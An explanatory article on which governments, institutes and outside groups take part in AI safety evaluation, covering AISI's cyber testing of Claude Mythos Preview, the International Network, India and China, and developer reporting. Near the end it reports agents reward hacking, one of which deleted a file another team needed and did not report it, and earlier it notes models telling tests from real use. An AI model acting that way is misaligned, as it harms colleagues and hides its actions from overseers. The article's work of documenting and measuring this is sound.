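# Who takes part in AI safety evaluation: countries, institutes and civil society outside the AI labs

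## What is an AI safety evaluation, and who can carry one out?

An AI safety evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. The model is usually a general-purpose one, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, and the harms range from false medical advice to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The companies that train these models, known as developers or labs, run many of the tests. A test that a developer runs on its own model is a first-party evaluation, and a test by anyone else, with or without the developer's cooperation, is a third-party evaluation. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses a narrower definition of "third party" that includes only independent testers, and classes a tester under contract to the developer as a "second party".

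Experts use the word "evaluation" differently. When the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts for *Under the radar?* (2024), some meant only tests of the model and its outputs, while others included its effects on users and society. An audit is usually broader. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word for an outside examination of a company's claims, systems and practices that draws on non-public information.

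Governments began to set up institutes for outside testing of AI around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In summer 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that testing was still voluntary and at the companies' discretion. At a workshop that October, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to turn some practices into law.

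### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, reported how well a new model from the US developer Anthropic could break into computer networks. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is detailed enough for readers to follow the work step by step. Gaikwad (2026), an independent researcher in Bengaluru, ran a much smaller test for *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, using one laptop for about two hours to put 100 test requests to a freely downloadable model in six languages.

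Both tests start from a choice of harm. AISI has followed the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It chose that subject itself, which requires staff who know what a dangerous level of skill looks like. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links ten government institutes and similar bodies. In its *Best Practice* guide of July 2026, it advises evaluators to settle why they are testing, and then to define exactly what they will measure and what they will leave out, before they run any tests. Gaikwad took the requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and so relied on someone else's list of harms. Outsiders with little money will often have to do the same. Gaikwad considers this a serious limit because existing lists reflect the English language, US and UK law and Western institutions, and searching harder within a list will rarely reveal a harm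 that its writers left off.

The evaluator then needs tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models. Red-teaming is more open-ended, with people or programs attacking a system to find inputs that make it misbehave. AISI used "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over that network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Only people with security expertise can build such a network. Some secrecy also helps, because a model that was trained on the questions may score higher than it should. Gaikwad used software to translate the HarmBench requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. This costs almost nothing, but it loses the slang, religious references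 and local euphemisms that a real attack might use, which have to be written by someone who knows the language and the place.

Evaluators also need access to the model, and this is where outsiders depend most on other people's permission. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's internal workings, including the signals that pass through it as it computes, and can retrain it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts a grey-box level between the two, where evaluators might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Deeper access can expose abilities that questioning alone misses, because no one can try more than a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. It also raises the risk that the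 developer's trade secrets, or in the worst case the model itself, will leak. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage this risk with safeguards that other industries already use.

Pre-release access is permission to test a model before it is released. An evaluator without it can find a danger only after the public has been exposed to it, and has to work through whatever filters the developer has placed around the product. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

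AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It gets such access under voluntary agreements, which leave the decision with the developer and, at times, with the developer's government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Gaikwad needed nobody's consent to use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because it is an open-weight model, which means that its developer has published the numerical values that make it work. Anyone with a suitable machine can run it and look inside, but only because Meta, the developer, decided to publish those values.

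Running the test takes computing power and skill. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The model got further as the budget grew, right up to the limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further still with more tokens. An evaluator with a tenth of that budget would have reported a weaker model. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a common test of software repair, costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the figure in the thousands for some models and raises the concern that small academic groups cannot keep up.

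The skill lies in elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. If evaluators tune the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, the score will be too high. The Network therefore suggests, as a rough guide, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and keeping the other 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final run.

Scoring was simple for AISI, because a model has either completed a step or not. AISI reported that Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated network in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Free-text answers are harder to score, and reading thousands of them is slow, so evaluators often use an automated judge, a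 language model that scores another model's answers. The Network advises them to check a representative sample of the judge's verdicts against human ones. Gaikwad's automated judge marked six of 25 Yoruba answers in one category as unsafe (24 per cent), but Gaikwad says no Yoruba speaker has verified the verdicts, which more computing power could not have done.

Evaluators then have to interpret the results. AISI's simulated network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has a way in, but could not tell from the test whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, aimed at industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.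 Gaikwad found no unsafe answers to 75 English requests and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in the other five languages. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013), although the figure for any single language is very uncertain and some of the gap may come from bad translation or bad grading.

It is easy to read too much into a clean result, meaning one with no harmful answers. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate *r* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of one in a hundred, 75 requests will all come back clean about 47 per cent of the time, so a model with that failure rate could easily have produced the English score of zero. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million clean trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a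 more general limit of this kind and compares eight sets of tests with it. The tests were adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Bengio and colleagues also describe how models now more often distinguish tests from real use, in which case their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

The last step is publication. AISI published its findings under its own name, and Gaikwad posted the code and data for anyone to rerun. Developers usually publish results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Model cards are an older and often shorter format. System cards frequently cite outside findings, but Brundage and colleagues write that when those findings rest on non-public access, the public can rarely see the contract, and the developer can influence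 the timing, the scope and whether anything is published at all. Evaluators sometimes withhold material for their own reasons. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about aims and methods but would withhold, for example, test questions about biological weapons.

### The kinds of outsider

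AISI is the best-known government institute in this field. In October 2026 a British minister said it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Nonprofit evaluators do similar work without government backing. In 2025 one of them, METR, obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Outside evaluators may have to take such statements on trust.

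University groups more often study evaluation methods. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers offered the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) their findings on how reliably AI agents perform. NIST is a standards body that writes technical guidance others may adopt. The categories overlap, since NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models in partnership with US developers.

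Community networks bring together people who know a particular language, place or profession. The clearest case in Gaikwad's paper is UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark for African languages whose queries were written by 155 African experts in various fields. Such networks contribute at the start of an evaluation, by choosing harms and writing tasks. This work requires knowing what to ask, and a large computing budget is little help without that knowledge.

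### Results, standards and shared knowledge

These groups produce different things, and a country or organisation may help produce one but none of the others. Test results, such as AISI's figures for Mythos Preview, apply to a particular model at a particular time and go out of date quickly.

Organisations do not need a laboratory to take part in setting standards for how AI is tested. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) is voluntary draft guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Civil rights groups responded with a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). By August, NIST was seeking comments on another draft, a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

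Shared knowledge is broader and slower to build. It includes incident reports, which record cases where an AI system failed or someone misused it, and scientific assessments that bring together many studies. The *International AI Safety Report* is the main example of such an assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and the writing team had full discretion over the text. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, including Nigeria and Rwanda, neither of which belongs to the Network. The panel's role was to give technical feedback on the report, not to produce the evidence it summarises.

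### Why outside tests matter

Hardly anyone who read AISI's findings on Mythos Preview could have repeated the test. Only about 50 companies had access to the model at the time, according to the news site The Decoder, and few readers could have built the simulated network or paid for the runs. Regulators, insurers, buyers and the public are in the same position with most advanced models. NIST counts procurement specialists and business managers among the users of evaluation reports, and they have to act on results they can't produce themselves.

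One option is to rely on the developer's own tests. The developer knows its model best, but it also has a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their questions or sign off early when a launch is near. The same paper offers some evidence that outside testing changes what reaches the market. AISI and CAISI found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them. Outside evaluators are more credible, but the developer usually decides how much of a model they see, and they often see too little to judge its risks.

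## Which countries and organisations take part?

AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. Some other governments have institutes that test models or study how to test them, and nine governments and the European Union cooperate through the Network. Most countries have no such institute.

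### From Bletchley to the Network

Britain set up the first publicly funded AI safety institute in November 2023, just after the summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States created one within NIST the same month (Sengupta 2026, *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Sengupta dates the Network from that summit, while the British government dates it from November 2024, when the members first met, in San Francisco. The later date is better for the start of a working body, since the Seoul statement only announced an intention.

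A British government press release of December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list was the same when they met in Seoul in July 2026. France is also represented through the EU, so the ten members cover 35 countries, none of them in Latin America or South Asia. Members do not seem to have needed a working institute to join, because Australia already belonged when its government announced one in 2025.

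The press release also announced a new name for the Network, previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members had confirmed the new name in San Diego the week before, and the British government said the change reflected a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The two best-known members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, which Sengupta reads as a turn from AI's broader effects on society towards security. The Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI later that year. In May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of a related consortium, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

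Members kept testing for dangerous abilities after the name change, as AISI's work on Mythos Preview four months later shows. But the new name fits what the Network produces, which is mostly advice on method. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), the members agree that evaluators should publish enough for others to repeat the work, estimate the uncertainty in their results and consider other languages and cultures. They did not settle whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. Without one, a test can show that a model has an ability but not whether the ability is dangerous, which matters more for safety work than for measurement.

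Britain became the Network Coordinator at the same time, a role that involves organising and drafting. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) undertook to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance during 2026, and the Network completed its first guide in July. The announcement gives Britain no authority over other members' tests, but whoever writes the first draft has some influence over the result. AISI says the guide builds mainly on a NIST document, so much of it draws on British and American work. Smaller institutes have contributed papers on particular questions. France's INESIA wrote about what to test when money and time are short, and Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system, meaning the model together with the product around it.

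### Money, staff and legal powers

AISI has far more money than its US counterpart, although the published totals are hard to reconcile. According to the New York Times story, AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, while the US centre has about $10 million in funding for 2026. AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* (2026). These sums may overlap, so the annual figures are the safest to compare. At the exchange rate in the New York Times story, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times the US figure.

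The gap will probably grow. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The pledge followed months of growing concern over security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

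The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the British science and technology department. It advertises over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to the best models. CAISI is the US federal body responsible for evaluating the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). It has had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and Arvind Raman was to replace him, according to *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026).

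The United States also has a much larger group of organisations around CAISI. The NIST consortium began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280, including companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments. It now has six working groups, on subjects including evaluation methods and chemical and biological security. Membership is poor evidence of activity, however, and FedScoop points out that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements.

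AISI and CAISI test models by agreement, and their money and staff do not give them a right to access a model. AISI also neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (2026) explains. The European Union has stronger powers than either institute. Its AI Act allows the European Commission, through its AI Office, to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that refuse. A legal right to test is of limited use without people who can do the testing, though, and the New York Times story describes many governments as lacking the technical understanding to police AI.

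The Asian and African members have smaller or more specialised roles. Singapore's institute is part of the country's Digital Trust Centre and has focused on multilingual testing and on safeguards for AI in public services. Japan's is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, and has published guidance on red-teaming. Neither institute has the power to block a model. Singapore, Japan and Kenya have all joined the Network's joint tests. Sengupta sees Kenya's seat as important symbolic progress for the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania), but notes that members still differ greatly in capacity and that shared benchmarks may not reflect the languages and societies of poorer countries.

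### India's delayed institute

India announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025. It was planned to link the electronics and IT ministry with companies and research institutions across the country in a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The ministry did not advertise for a director until May 2026, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square, a policy initiative, wrote in the Hindustan Times that October. A few days later Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, still referred to the institute's "formal constitution" as a future event, according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026). Mint's *AI governance* (2026) described efforts to make the institute operational as "underway" in mid-November.

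Some safety work has gone ahead without it. Shrivastava counted 13 projects in the part of the Mission devoted to safe and trusted AI, and in February 2026 the health ministry launched a platform for benchmarking medical AI. Ayush also quotes Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, who said that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. That may be too sweeping, depending on what counts as a safety benchmark. Chaudhuri's claim that no Indian body works solely on independently testing and assessing the models that reach Indian users is narrower and harder to dispute. Without such a body, Chaudhuri expects India to end up following standards it had no part in writing.

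India has more than enough computing hardware for a testing institute, so a shortage does not explain the delay. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or more than $1 billion), of which 4,563 crore is for computing, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). By June 2026 it had brought in more than 45,000 graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, and by August 237 projects had used its subsidised computing. India has so far put its effort into building models. In November the government presented three built in India, the largest of which handles over 100 human and programming languages. The country still relies heavily on foreign companies for advanced models and chips.

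### China's institutions

China is not a member of the Network, though the New York Times story lists it among the countries with an institute similar to Britain's. In practice, several Chinese organisations share the work. The clearest guide to them is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Its contributors include the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (to which Zeng belongs), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a government research institute) and Shanghai AI Lab. People from the developers Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax also took part, as did academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself.

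Law plays a larger role in China's system than in the British AISI's. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, China is developing safety assessments and labels for AI-generated content through its 2023 rules on generative AI services and its 2025 labelling rules. The government has also published two versions of an AI safety governance framework. These documents show that China has rules and bodies to apply them, but they are weak evidence of how well those bodies can test a model.

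China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue for a global system centred on the United Nations, and they think export controls and technological rivalry are leaving countries less room to cooperate on safety. By October 2026, Chaudhuri had listed the Chinese-led organisation among the places where AI standards were emerging, alongside a US-led initiative called Pax Silica and the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. China and the United States are also talking directly, and during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava responded that India and other countries should have a part in any rules that come out of such talks.

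China is not a member of the Network, but Britain's AISI has tested Chinese models. It found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI needed no agreement with China because both models are open-weight. The leading US models are closed, so a Chinese institute would need the American developer's consent to examine one before release.

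### How to measure the concentration

The best-known figures on exclusion come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a United Nations advisory body, published in September 2024. The advisory body looked at seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were parties to none. The initiatives were sets of principles, declarations and a treaty negotiation, so the figures show which countries helped write or endorse rules, not which ones can test a model. The count of seven also depends on the choice of initiatives, because one was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and no other country could have been party to all of them. The figure of 118 is more informative, since several of the other initiatives were open to countries outside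 the G7.

It is also out of date as a guide to who signs declarations. Sengupta reports that 92 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, whereas fewer than 30 countries had signed the one from Bletchley. But signing takes a government little effort, and many of the countries that signed in New Delhi could not carry out even a modest evaluation.

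Seats in the Network are more relevant, because members at least discuss how to test. Kenya holds the only African seat of the ten, although the African Union has 55 members. Africa's share of model production is smaller still. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) describes the continent as largely a consumer of the most advanced AI systems. But a country can test models without building them, as Gaikwad's laptop test and the UbuntuGuard benchmark show.

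Figures on research are harder to interpret. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) collects several. China holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 per cent, yet US companies build the strongest models, so patents are a poor measure of the ability to build or test such systems. Companies produced 55 per cent of notable AI models, but this figure concerns the split between industry and universities more than that between countries. Okolo and Raji also find that most countries of the Global South are underrepresented at the leading machine learning conferences. Conference papers are probably the closest of these measures to safety research, but they cover the whole field, and a country could publish many of them without producing any safety benchmarks. A count of safety papers and benchmarks by country would be more useful, though it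 would still miss the unpublished tests that developers and government institutes run.

### Why so few countries take part

Most of the companies whose models AISI tests are American, which gives the US government a way to influence them that other governments lack. Britain has partly made up for this with early investment, skilled staff and agreements with companies, including London-based Google DeepMind. A government without a major developer, a large budget or an established institute has little to offer in return for access to models.

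Computing costs are also a barrier, though a smaller one than they first appear. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, and the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Evaluators don't have to train a leading model, and they can rent computing power from abroad, but they do have to pay for long test runs. AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The French institute suggests that evaluators with small budgets first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go further only where those find something. This saves money, but a light test could miss an ability that appears only after a long run.

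Skilled people may be harder to get than computers. Large technology companies in rich countries pay salaries that organisations in the Global South cannot match, and Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI research talent goes abroad. Even the British government has to compete for staff. The New York Times story describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who turned down the prospect of a technology job in San Francisco to work at AISI, where he leads a red team. AISI says it is set up to work like a start-up within government. An institute in Nairobi would have to compete for staff with AISI as well as with technology companies.

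Governments also differ in what they want from AI. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies and policy frameworks from 13 countries. All 13 countries strongly emphasised economic development. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as low in six of the 13, including Egypt and Senegal, and as high only in Nigeria and Morocco. The risks that the documents discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They contained little about the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable models.

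One explanation is that governments with urgent needs in health, education and electricity treat AI safety as something that can wait. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept this but object that some of the harms have already occurred. In Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. Iluobe and Selvan also acknowledge that their material shows how governments present AI in public, which may differ from what those governments do. These results also don't necessarily show a lack of interest in safety, because a government that worries about election disinformation or job losses does care about AI's harms, even if they differ from the hacking and biological weapons that take up much of AISI's time.

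Summits have affected who takes part, but not every country invited to one has joined the Network. China and India both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither joined the Network a year later. India was still not a member when it hosted the February 2026 summit, where the Network planned to hold its next meeting. Since 2023, the summits have drawn in more countries and expanded their focus from the dangers of the most advanced models to include economic growth and inclusion, while the Network has kept the same ten members.

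## What do developers report about their own models, and what do outsiders add?

Governments without a testing institute depend on results that others publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of what those results cover about models' effects on society. It compares 186 reports that developers published when they released their models with 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and the other 20 came from developers that had tested their own models alongside those of rivals.

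### Scoring the reports

The study covered seven subjects. Three concern what a model produces: bias and stereotypes, harmful or culturally sensitive content, and worse performance for some groups than for others. The other four are privacy, environmental impact, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label training data and moderate content.

Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report scored 0 if it left the subject out, 1 if it gave only a vague assurance that the developer checks for a problem, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand or repeat the test. The rule for costs was easier, since a developer could score 1 by naming the chips or the running time, which might help a reader estimate the cost. Two volunteers separately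 scored 390 of the items and agreed exactly on 85 per cent of them.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Some of that gap comes from the method. A release report scored 0 for every subject it left out, but an outside study entered the data only if it had tested something. Reuel and colleagues also limited outside papers to peer-reviewed ones, while including developers' blog posts and press releases, and reviewers tend to ask for the detail that earns a 3. Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, calculated from the paper's tables. Third-party evaluations are still more detailed, but the gap is perhaps half as large as the difference between the original averages.

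The table shows coverage by subject. Its averages combine the paper's separate figures for each type of developer. An outside study that tested several models counts once for each model.

| Subject | Release reports that cover it | Average score of release reports (0–3) | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.7 | 465 |
| Harmful or sensitive content | 50% | 0.9 | 1,388 |
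| Unequal performance | 35% | 0.7 | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 0.7 | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.3 | 162 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 0.5 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0.1 | 0 |

Among the large developers, Google's release reports had the highest average score (1.30), followed by those of Meta (1.18), OpenAI (0.74) and Anthropic (0.51). xAI's three reports scored 0 on everything. Universities averaged 0.77, companies and nonprofits 0.56, and government-linked developers 0.36, but these comparisons are weak because companies released 155 of the 186 models and universities only eight. After Reuel and colleagues adjusted for country, year and other factors, the clearest difference between types of developer was that universities and nonprofits reported more on environmental cost than companies did.

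The figures by country need similar care. US developers averaged 0.72, French ones 0.44 and Chinese ones 0.31. Canada's score of 1.0 comes from a single company, Cohere, and India's 0.57 from a single model.

Outsiders mostly test well-known models. US models received the most third-party testing, followed by Chinese models. Reuel and colleagues found 134 outside results on sensitive content for Alibaba's models and 127 for Google's, but only one for models from G42 in the United Arab Emirates. They acknowledge that their search favoured prominent models, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, a country that builds its own model to depend less on foreign companies may find that hardly anyone else has tested it.

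### Why reporting on bias and the environment fell

Release reports became less informative as the number of models grew. The reports' average score for information on environmental impact fell from about 1.7 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2023 and 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. For bias, the average score fell from about 0.9 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2024 and stayed there.

New developers with poor reporting habits could have pulled these averages down, since the study has 17 models from 2022 and 74 from 2024, but established developers also reported less than they used to. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vague statements for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The trend for bias is the less certain of the two, because the average rose to 1.09 in the last quarter studied, its highest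 since early 2023. That quarter had only 11 models, so the rise could be due to chance.

The researchers interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, showed them the trends and asked why reporting had fallen. An employee of a US company said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. An interviewee at a Canadian company said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies stayed quiet to avoid looking bad. A university researcher said that bias depends heavily on context and that good tests for it do not exist.

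The technical explanation may be right for bias, privacy and labour, where reliable methods are scarce. It can't explain the fall in environmental reporting, because developers had already shown they could do it. Reuel and colleagues attribute that fall to a change in incentives. This fits their interviewees' comments that companies keep testing for toxic output because they worry a model will embarrass them. The US employee who spoke about bias also said that evaluations often run only if they help a product sell, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Ten interviews are a small basis for these conclusions, especially as seven interviewees were in the United States and only five worked for companies.

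### What only the developer knows

Outsiders tend to test what they can observe by using a model. Anyone with access can ask it about different ethnic groups or compare its answers in two dialects. About half of the third-party results in the study concern harmful or sensitive content, and none concern labour. Outsiders can't work out from a model's answers how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, or for what pay.

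Outsiders can estimate a model's environmental impact if they know the hardware and how long it ran. The study found nine third-party results on the environmental impact of models from EleutherAI, a small nonprofit that publishes its models openly. It found none for Anthropic's models, although it found 36 on their unequal performance. Emissions depend on where the data centre gets its electricity as well as how much it uses. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't give out a data centre's zip code.

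Developers sometimes publish missing results after they release a model. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results about a year and a half later, after many people had chosen the model without that information.

The study measured what developers and outsiders published, so it can't show how much testing developers did in private. Its abstract describes third-party coverage as "more rigorous", but the scoring doesn't support that, because a detailed account of a badly designed test could still earn a 3. Reuel and colleagues also left out the tests that AISI, METR and Apollo Research run in cooperation with developers, because most of these concern dangers such as biological weapons. A developer with a low score may therefore have done extensive work on catastrophic risks.

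### Checking a claim about hacking

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in two skills, finding software flaws and exploiting them (turning a known flaw into a working attack). A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear how much humans had contributed to the results. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and assessed the two skills separately.

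Epoch AI's analysis supported the claim about exploiting flaws. It combined about 15 sets of hacking tests into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

Some observers had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, and Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Several early comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. The stronger version completed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it, and Mythos Preview had failed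 it in AISI's first report.

Epoch AI was less convinced by the claim about finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. They had reportedly already run other AI tools on the code, so curl was an unusually hard case and a poor guide to how the model would do on ordinary software.

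Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview is probably better because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. Testing this would require comparing old and new models on the same budget. Epoch AI knew of no public test of this skill that was still hard enough to show a difference between them.

This review used other people's results, many of them from developers. One of Anthropic's own tests was among those that raised Mythos Preview's score the most. Developers and outside evaluators can also count success differently. AISI reports how often a model succeeds on a single attempt, while OpenAI's figures for one set of puzzles count a success if any of 12 attempts works. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts would score 20 per cent by AISI's method and about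 93 per cent (1 − 0.8¹²) by OpenAI's. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who compared them directly would badly misjudge the models.

### Counting how often agents cheat

An outside evaluator can avoid this problem by running every developer's models through the same tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the US security startup Gray Swan, includes such a comparison of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The comparison measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing the task properly. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private.

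*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

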